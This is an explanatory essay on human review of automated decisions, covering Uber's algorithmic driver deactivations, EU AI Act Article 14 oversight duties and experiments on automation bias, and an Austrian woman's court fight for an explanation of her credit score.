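The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already considered a human signature of this kind in April 2023, in a separate set of cases. In the first, the British App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) represented four former drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon. Uber had accused them of fraud, which they denied, and closed their accounts. According to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*, the union alleged that Uber had neither shown the drivers the evidence nor let them appeal.

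A lower court, the Amsterdam District Court, had reached different conclusions on this question in two 2021 cases. In one, it did not accept that Uber had suspended these drivers without human input, as Vice's *Landmark Ruling Forces Uber to Share Data With Drivers in the Netherlands* reports. In the other, which Uber had not defended, it treated dismissals as fully automated. It gave Uber one week to restore the accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

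On appeal, Uber described a two-stage process. Software with dozens of rules looked for signs of fraud. Two employees of its risk team then had to examine other facts and confirm or rule out the suspicion. As Uber described it, this is the kind of assessment that regulators ask for in their guidance.

For three of the drivers, the court was not persuaded that Uber's staff had played a real part in the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's analysis, Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the result, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Uber also could not point to other drivers whom its Kraków team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision. It had therefore not shown that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*.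 The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

The court found that Uber had failed to prove its Kraków employees weighed the evidence, not that they had ignored it. A company that relies on human review therefore needs records of what its reviewers did. Article 22 entitled the fourth driver to a human decision, and he got one, but he still lost his account. The right is limited because an interviewer may have decided in advance, and even a careful one may be wrong.

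The court gave two more judgments the same day. According to WageIndicator, other British drivers in one case wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated average ratings, and drivers for Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, asked in the other about its allocation of rides, a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". The court found that several of these processes also produced automated decisions under Article 22, so a decision can be significant even if the driver keeps the account.

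Uber had also argued that telling drivers how it detected fraud would reveal trade secrets and help people avoid detection. The court did not accept this as a reason to refuse all information. It ordered Uber to give drivers enough of the data behind the deactivations to check whether Uber had used it accurately and lawfully. Six months later, in October 2023, the District Court ruled that Uber had still not complied in the case of two drivers. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

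### What makes a review real

Suppose the police close the main road from an airport, and an Uber driver has to take a 14-kilometre route instead of the recommended 9-kilometre one. Uber's software flags the driver because the trip was 56% longer than recommended, which looks like an attempt to raise the fare. A reviewer who sees only "detour, 56%" will probably confirm the flag, but one who can look at a map of the trip and read the driver's reply may clear it up in a few minutes.

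The rulings and the regulators' guidance suggest five conditions for a real review. The first is timing. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Monique Verdier, the deputy chair of the Dutch regulator, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. The reviewer also needs the authority to reverse the result, the competence to judge it, and a file with all the relevant evidence, including the driver's account. Finally, the reviewer must be free to disagree. In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch regulator said reviewers must be able to overrule an algorithm and must do so when the case calls for it. The table applies these conditions to the detour.

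| Condition | What it requires | For the driver with the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A person decides before the block takes effect | The flag goes to a reviewer and the account stays open |
| Authority | The reviewer can reject the flag | She can close the case and remove the suspicion from his record |
| Competence | The reviewer knows what the flag measures and how it goes wrong | She knows that the software compares distances and ignores road closures |
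| Case file | The reviewer sees the evidence and the driver's reply | She has the GPS trace, the recommended route, that day's closures and his message |
| Freedom to disagree | The reviewer has enough time and suffers no penalty for rejecting flags | Her targets do not count cleared drivers against her |

The last condition is the easiest for a company to undermine without breaking any written rule. A reviewer who has to clear 400 flags in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is too little time to read a map and a message. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether reviewers are free to disagree. If reviewers confirm 99% of flags, the software may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving whatever they see. A company could find out by adding flags it knows to be false and counting how many the reviewers reject. Such tests are worthwhile because experiments on human oversight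 have found that people often fail to correct a machine's errors even when they are allowed to.

Meeting this demand doesn't require the model's weights. Uber needs to let someone pause the process between the flag and the block, which it can do by changing how it handles the software's output, without changing the software. The reviewer needs the evidence behind the flag, because even if she understood the weights perfectly, she couldn't learn from them that the police had closed the road.

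If Uber waits for a human review before blocking an account, a driver who is committing fraud can keep working in the meantime. A passenger's report of an assault may also justify an immediate block. For a disputed fare, Uber could withhold the money for that trip and leave the account open. For an emergency, it could have someone on duty who can decide within minutes. Both measures would cost money, mostly for staff.

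A learned model makes the evidence harder to supply. A rule about detours points to a particular trip, but a model may combine hundreds of signals into a fraud probability of 0.91 without identifying any event that a person could check. An engineer may then have to query the model or examine its internals to find out which trips raised the score, although the reviewer needs only the trips themselves. If the company cannot find anything for her to check, she can only agree or disagree with a number. Her review is then symbolic, however conscientious she is, and the company has no good basis for taking away someone's income.

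Someone reviewing a driver's low ratings can look for a run of bad scores from one evening, or for signs that passengers marked the driver down because of his accent. Individual trip ratings would help with both checks. According to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*, the District Court ordered Uber in 2021 to disclose these ratings in a form that protected passengers' identities. But a driver may accept that every rating is accurate and still object to Uber's policy of letting passengers' opinions decide who can work. A reviewer who applies that policy cannot settle the objection.

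### Why drivers organised as a group

Drivers who want to challenge a policy need to know how it treats other drivers. Their own records show what they earned on each trip, but not whether the app offered a colleague nearby a better one. Social Europe's *UK gig drivers recognised as workers* argues that without access to data, drivers cannot even work out how much they earn or how the company allocates work. A survey by the Dutch regulator found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

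Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that worked with the ADCU on the Amsterdam cases, collects drivers' data so that they can make such comparisons. Uber argued that drivers who requested data as part of a collective campaign were abusing their rights. The District Court rejected this argument in 2021 and confirmed that unions and others could set up a shared data trust, according to TaxiPoint's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*.

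The Dutch foundation WIE International has since used pooled data in a much larger claim against Uber. The claim, described in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the foundation's 2026 summons, covers drivers in seven countries, including the UK, who have worked through the app since December 2020. The foundation alleges that Uber breaks Article 22 by setting pay and allocating rides automatically. The economic consultancy Oxera analysed trip records that drivers had obtained through data requests. It preliminarily estimated that 48% of the Dutch drivers in the data ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the British data, the share was 66.7% and the average loss was £5,337 a year.

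No driver could have produced these estimates alone, but they are one side's evidence and no court has tested them. The drivers who requested their data may differ from those who didn't request it. Hourly earnings can also fall because more drivers join or fewer people travel, so the claimants will have to show that the automated system caused the losses.

Uber can have a person check each permanent deactivation, but having a person decide every fare and ride offer is impractical, because Uber has only a few seconds before the passenger opens another app. For pay and ride allocation, drivers need influence over the rules and a way to detect their effects, which are matters for collective bargaining and oversight.

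### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives workers individual and collective rights. Only a human may decide to suspend a worker or close an account. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, give written reasons for blocking an account, and answer requests for review within two weeks. These rights also cover self-employed drivers. They apply even if a system only supports the decision, so a driver would no longer have to prove that the human involvement was symbolic before getting a review. The directive also protects employees who supervise these systems from being dismissed or otherwise punished for overriding the systems.

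Workers' representatives gain a right to be informed and consulted before a platform introduces or substantially changes such systems. Platforms must also provide a private channel through which workers can contact each other. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) explains the value of this with a case from Bologna. In 2020 a court there found that the delivery company Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced workers' access to shifts after they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. A reviewer looking at one rider's missed shifts could easily overlook the rule's effect on strikers as a group.

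The directive also presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employment may bring sick pay and a minimum wage, which human review cannot provide.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to an EUobserver count reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. France, where the complaint against Uber began, missed the deadline, as did the Netherlands. Drivers in these countries generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company without a national law, so for now they depend mainly on the GDPR.

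### Looser rules on automated decisions

The GDPR's protection may weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to PPC Land, it would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would clarify that a company may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it. A platform could then argue more easily that automated blocking is necessary for its contract with drivers, but it would still have to offer human intervention afterwards.

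The UK, where most of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked, has already gone further by replacing its general prohibition with permission to automate most significant decisions, although strict limits remain for sensitive data. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so adding a symbolic reviewer should not exempt a company from these requirements there either.

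Both changes move human review from before the decision to after it. A later review can still meet the conditions of authority, competence, evidence and freedom to disagree. But the driver whose road the police had closed would have to wait for the review without an income, and Uber would have less reason to hurry than if the account had stayed open.

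## The overseer's power to overrule under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The Uber drivers asked for a person to look at their cases, and a person who checks a computer's recommendations must judge which ones to trust. A recruiter, for example, can do harm by rejecting good recommendations as well as by accepting bad ones. In Article 14 of the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the EU asked for systems that an overseer can understand, overrule and stop. Researchers have tested how well people use the power to overrule, and many of the results are discouraging.

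### What the article requires

Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems. Some are listed in an annex to the Act, including systems for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are parts of products such as medical devices and machinery. The Act divides duties between the provider, which makes the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

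The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

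The fourth paragraph lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to a recruiter whose employer uses software to read CVs and recommend whom to interview.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | For the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand | Know what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and failures | She knows that the software often misreads CVs with two columns |
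| (b) Notice | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | She reads some CVs before she looks at the recommendation |
| (c) Interpret | Read the output correctly, with whatever tools are available | She knows that a score of 80 is a rank among applicants, not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| (d) Disregard | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | She interviews someone the software rejected |
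| (e) Stop | Intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt | She stops the automatic rejection emails when a whole batch looks wrong |

For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place, the fifth paragraph adds that two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

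The clauses describe abilities and don't set a number of errors that an overseer must catch. They also leave most practical matters open. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these into questions for employers, such as when an overseer should override the system, how she will know when such a case comes up, and whether she can correct a misread CV herself or only accept or reject the result.

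Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines. But the deployer remains free to organise its own resources, so a provider can deliver software with a clear override button to an employer that gives recruiters 30 seconds per CV. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines this uneven division of responsibility. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, although the deployer mostly controls the workload and incentives that encourage it.

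*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, a system stays high-risk if the person who reviews its output before a decision cannot actually overturn that output, so an employer cannot avoid the rules by adding a reviewer who lacks that power.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), came into force six days earlier. It is the AI part of the Digital Omnibus and, unlike the proposed changes to the GDPR, is already law. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, but it moved the start date for the systems in the annex to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus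 on AI has been published*.

The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* covers a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private employer using CV software in November 2027 may never have to comply with Article 14 if the supplier never redesigns the software.

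### When overruling adds errors

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. The recruiter overrules 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Each recommendation is a yes or a no, so overruling a wrong one corrects it and overruling a right one introduces an error.

Corrected: 50 × 0.6 = 30

Spoiled: 950 × 0.1 = 95

Errors after oversight: 50 − 30 + 95 = 115

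The recruiter has some skill, since she is six times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one. Her overruling still more than doubles the number of errors, because there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that she corrects, and *s* the share of right ones that she spoils. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

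*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

or, put differently, if *c*/*s* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. With 5% of recommendations wrong, she must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong one as a right one. If she still catches 60% of the errors, she can afford to overrule no more than about 3% of the right recommendations. If the software improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the required ratio rises to 99. Better software therefore needs a more discerning overseer.

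Equivalently, oversight reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct, which an employer can check without knowing how often the software errs. Here only 30 of 125 overrides (24%) are correct, and rechecking a sample would show that most are wrong.

The count gives every error equal weight, but errors often differ in how much harm they do. A good applicant whom the software wrongly rejects may lose a job, whereas interviewing an unsuitable one takes an hour of the employer's time. The recruiter's work is worthwhile despite the higher count if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than 95/30, or about 3.2, times as harmful as those she introduces.

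Clause (b) covers only the danger of trusting the system too much. But with software this accurate, a small rise in unwarranted suspicion can do more harm than a large rise in vigilance prevents. If a warning about automation bias led the recruiter to catch 70% of the errors instead of 60%, but also to overrule 12% of the right recommendations instead of 10%, she would correct five more errors and overrule 19 more right recommendations.

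### What happens when people oversee

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany, who served as the "applicants", to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who had done well. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and a "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

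Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had advice from the fair model, some from the generic one, and some had none. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had actually performed. The researchers told those advised by the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, these professionals followed the generic model's advice as readily as others followed the fair model's. Without any advice, professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed that preference but did not reduce bias over nationality. The generic model led professionals to favour men and discriminate against Italians.

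But the professionals did not defer much to either model. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. This distrust didn't protect applicants from the model's bias, because a small influence in the same direction, repeated over many choices, changed who got picked. The stakes were only a few euros, and a real recruiter might take more care. Still, these people had relevant jobs and knew about the system's main defect, which is roughly what clause (a) requires. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate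 it.

Showing people how a model works does not necessarily help either. In the classic experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of apartments in New York. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions from a simple model, which used either two features or eight. Some also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw the model as a black box.

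Participants who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so in one sense they understood it, but they were no better at using it. To test oversight, the study included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than those who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People also corrected the model better in an experiment where they estimated every price before learning there was a model.

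These participants were ordinary people with little at stake, so their results may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies of explanations and none in four others. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. When studies of such experts did find the bias, it was much weaker.

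Expertise does not fully protect overseers from being misled by an AI, however. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved an expert's estimate across a 25% threshold, correcting 29 wrong judgements and overturning 38 right ones. The rate of wrongly overturned judgements stayed at about 7% under time pressure, though the pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

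Military training may help people resist bad advice. In an identification task in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, switched to an AI's wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. If overseers of accurate systems do the same, rejecting correct advice will do more harm than accepting wrong advice, as in the example of the recruiter's 95 spoiled recommendations.

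The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to fix wrong labels if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned interface for checking the work of AI agents helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

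The best-known case of oversight that worked comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time a technical fault produced wrong scores, and a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. Staff had heard the caller's allegations and could compare the score with them, whereas participants in the apartment experiments had little to go on except the model and a list of features.

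### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws like Article 14 can do harm. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green found that they rarely cite evidence that people can do what the rules require.

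He thinks they mostly can't. People struggle to tell good predictions from bad ones, explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists after training. It is also odd for an agency to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is right may be harder than making one.

Under some guidance, decisions count as automated if officials agree with the algorithm too often. Green objects that an agency expecting frequent overrides should fix the algorithm or stop using it. The recruiter's figures support his objection. She overrules one recommendation in eight. An inspector would see this as healthy independence, but the applicants would be better off if she approved every recommendation.

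The second half of his argument is political. Promising human oversight makes a bad system acceptable to the public, and when something goes wrong, the person closest to the decision is blamed. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limits.

Green's most serious example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed its human users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. If so, an overseer who rejected every match would nearly always have been right. Green holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible, because they chose to use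 a system known for its low accuracy on Black faces in a city with a large Black population.

Even perfect overseers would not satisfy him. If a system is unjust because it expands police surveillance, catching its mistakes makes it more effective and harder to oppose.

Green defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. His critics disagree with him partly because they define it more broadly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also include people who monitor results over weeks, retrain or redesign the system, or enforce legal duties. They accept that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, but treat this as a reason to design it better.

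The broader kind of oversight is better suited to addressing the discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Suppose hiring software recommends 150 of 500 men and 100 of 500 equally qualified women. A recruiter who sees one pair of CVs at a time may find every recommendation defensible. Someone who adds up the recommendations sees that the software chose 30% of the men and 20% of the women, and can have it changed.

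### Can better oversight answer him?

Training is the cheapest remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers practise on cases where their teachers know the system is wrong, which at least gives them experience of its failures. It also recommends that overriding the system should not damage their careers. In interviews with 13 of the professionals in the European study, participants complained that they never learned whether their own or the AI's choices had turned out well, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. But they also tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so training them to spot bias will achieve little if the company tolerates discrimination.

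Selective review has more promise because it gives the recruiter fewer correct recommendations to spoil. Suppose a warning flags 100 of the 1,000 recommendations, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. If she reviews only these, with the same skill as before, she corrects 24 of the 40 wrong ones and spoils 6 of the 60 right ones, so errors fall from 50 to 32. However, she doesn't see the other ten errors, which were not flagged.

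In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe and might have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, or a combination of these. Each clinician worked on three cases alone and six with an AI. For half of the clinicians, the AI withheld its doubtful predictions and told them the judgement was theirs.

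The main results cover the diagnoses on which the AI was likely to mislead. On these, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on their own, 50% when they saw the AI's predictions, and 55% when the AI withheld them. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to the level seen when clinicians worked alone, but they still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when working alone. They may have taken a withheld pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have pneumonia, although they had confirmed beforehand that it meant no such thing.

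The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which of the AI's predictions to hide, whereas a real warning system would miss some errors. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools at work recovered all of their lost accuracy when doubtful predictions were hidden. This suggests that training could help, but the analysis was exploratory, and these clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

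An employer could estimate *c* and *s* for the formula by planting cases with known answers, as Uber could do to check its reviewers. Estimating *s* requires a large sample. To be reasonably confident that a recruiter wrongly overrides no more than about 3% of right recommendations, the employer would have to see her handle about 95 of them without doing so once. The planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, or she may be more alert during the test than on an ordinary day.

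Such tests partly address Green's worry about blame. Once an employer has a report showing that its overseers raise the number of errors from 50 to 115, it can no longer plausibly blame one recruiter for one bad decision. The report would show what managers knew, as the Robodebt papers did.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must show in writing that the algorithm is reliable and appropriate for the decision, and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Where rules settle most of a decision and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would rely mostly on the algorithm, and he notes that too much human involvement could make the results worse. He would have people decide alone where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable.

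A fair test would compare the system alone, people alone, and people using the system, and would count each kind of error separately. Article 14 does not require such a test. This seems to me its most important omission, because a provider can supply all five listed abilities without anyone checking that overseers reduce harm. A test would not settle whether the use is just, which is why Green adds public approval. Its results also go out of date. Judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits, so a test in the first month would have misrepresented the third year.

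### Signs of error

The experiments suggest that an overseer mainly needs help finding the cases in which the system is likely to be wrong. Explaining the system's results is a different kind of help, because an explanation of a wrong result can be accurate. The apartment model set its price too high because there were three bathrooms, and anyone who read the formula could see that. Instead, a note saying that the apartment was unusual helped people by giving them a reason to doubt that the formula applied.

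The recruiter is in the same position. An explanation such as "Rejected for lack of recent experience" sounds equally convincing whether or not it is true. A warning such as "The software could not read page two of this CV" shows her where to look. Other useful signs are a score close to the cut-off, an applicant unlike any in the training data, and two records that contradict each other. She also benefits from information the software never had, as the Allegheny County staff did from the caller's account.

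The recruiter can use most of these signs without knowing anything about the software's internals. The provider can find many of the software's weak spots by comparing past recommendations with what happened later, and can program it to report unreadable pages. With a neural network, engineers may get a better warning by examining the values it computes, but the recruiter needs only the warning and a record of how reliable it is. In the example of selective review, 40% of the flagged recommendations are wrong, compared with about 1% of the others, so she should spend her time on the flagged ones and check only a random sample of the rest to make sure the warnings still work.

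An explanation becomes useful to the overseer once she knows where to look. If the software reports that it found no job after 2019, but page two of the CV lists one that began in 2021, she has a good reason to overrule it. To do so, she needs the CV, enough time to read it, and an override option that doesn't take much longer to use than "accept".

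## An Austrian customer's demand to know how her credit was scored

The recruiter could overrule the hiring software without knowing how it had scored a CV, but an applicant whom software turns down can't say what is wrong with her score until someone tells her what went into it. An Austrian woman, identified as CK in European court papers, spent years trying to find out what went into hers. A mobile phone operator had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with her because an automated assessment rated her credit too poor.

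A credit agency, Bisnode Austria (now Dun & Bradstreet Austria), made the assessment. CK demanded an explanation from the agency under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. This provision entitles the affected person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision falls under Article 22, the rule on automated decisions that the Uber drivers invoked.

### A good score and a refusal

The agency gave CK a score and told her that the calculation had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. This told her almost nothing, because someone has to turn an address into a number before a program can weight it, and the agency did not say what number it had used for her address or how that compared with the numbers for other addresses.

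The score was puzzling because it indicated that CK's credit was very good. In its request for European guidance, the Vienna Administrative Court thought it highly likely that the agency's information was untrue (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022). The agency may instead have calculated one result for the phone operator and a different one for CK.

By then she had already won once in court. Austria's data protection authority had ordered the agency to explain the score, and the agency had challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR and gave it two weeks to explain the logic, or at least to justify not doing so. The agency supplied nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but officials refused because they thought the agency had disclosed enough. She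 challenged that refusal at the Vienna court, which then had to decide what an explanation should contain.

### The expert's list

The Vienna court appointed a professor as its expert. The expert thought the agency should disclose the data about CK that it had turned into factors, such as her birth date, address and sex, and the value it had assigned to each. The expert also thought the agency should supply a simple formula that would produce her actual score when she entered those values.

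For each factor, the agency would have to show where the neighbouring values began. If it gave 5 points to people aged 25 to 29 and 8 points to people aged 30 to 39, a 29-year-old would learn that she got 5 points and would have got 8 at 30.

CK also needed a way to check whether all this was true, so the expert wanted a list of at least 100 scores the agency had calculated for other people by the same rule, mostly from the six months before and after hers. The agency could document all of them or let the court pick at least 25 to document. It would have to explain any score that did not fit the formula. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the agency's computer systems.

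An invented scorecard shows why other people's scores matter. Suppose an agency uses this formula and approves anyone who scores 0 or above:

score = −2 + 0.04 × income in thousands of euros + 0.1 × years at address − 1.2 × missed payments

An applicant earns €30,000, has lived at her address for 3 years and has missed one payment. Her score is

−2 + 1.2 + 0.3 − 1.2 = −1.7

The agency could falsely tell her that it looks only at income and that its formula is −2 + 0.01 × income. This formula also gives her −1.7, so she cannot detect the lie from her own score. But a man with the same income and time at his address, and no missed payments, really scores −0.5. The false formula also gives him −1.7, so comparing the two applicants exposes the lie.

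### What the Court of Justice required

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the GDPR entitled CK to all this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided in February, the CJEU ruled that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, concisely and in a form she can easily understand. A company must give this explanation even if its system is complex. A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because few people could follow either.

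Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in its preamble, which is not binding by itself, and in 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no such right existed. The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. It reasoned that people cannot properly contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it.

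The table compares the expert's list with this answer.

| Item | What the expert wanted | What the CJEU's answer means for it |
|---|---|---|
| CK's data | All the data that the agency turned into factors | She must be able to understand which data the agency used, and can obtain the data to check them |
| Formula | A simple formula that reproduces her score | A complex formula alone is not an adequate explanation |
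| Value of each factor | The number assigned to each item of her data | No specific duty; the explanation must make the procedure understandable |
| Intervals | The point at which each value would change | Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough |
| Other people's scores | At least 100, or 25 or more chosen by the court | A court or regulator sees protected data first and decides what CK may see |

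The expert wanted CK to be able to recalculate her score, while the CJEU mainly wanted her to understand it, which is more useful for most customers. But the Vienna court had also asked whether CK must get enough information to check that it was true, and the CJEU did not give her that power. It said she could obtain the credit profile that the agency had actually sent to the phone operator, and that the agency must explain why it differed from the good score. This helps CK because she already knew there was a discrepancy. A customer who receives a false but plausible explanation has no such clue that something is wrong.

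### Who may see a trade secret

Austrian law made checking harder because it generally denied people access to information about how their data was used if disclosure would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. It should not refuse her all information.

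With the invented scorecard, a judge might let the agency keep its exact weights secret but make it tell the applicant that a missed payment lowered her score by as much as €30,000 of extra income would have raised it (1.2 ÷ 0.04 = 30). The judge would have seen the real formula, so the agency could not safely claim that it looked only at income.

This arrangement lets someone other than the company check the explanation without the formula being made public. But the customer may have to sue before anyone checks it, and she depends on how well a judge or regulator can understand a scoring model. The Vienna court had needed a professor for that.

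### What happened in Austria afterwards

No published ruling appears to show whether CK got her explanation. But the judgment changed what Austrian authorities expected of other companies. Two weeks later, the data protection authority warned the trade body for credit agencies in a letter that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, since an explanation must deal with the individual case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). Agencies that failed to comply could face fines.

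In May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment to a complaint that another customer had made in 2018. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* does not name the agency, but it is probably the one in CK's case, because both merged with another company on the same day. The agency had denied making automated decisions and said it held no specific scores for this customer. The proceedings revealed that it had sent companies scores for him or her in 2016 and 2018, both indicating very good credit. The agency also claimed trade secrets, but did not hand over the supposedly secret information despite repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain itself.

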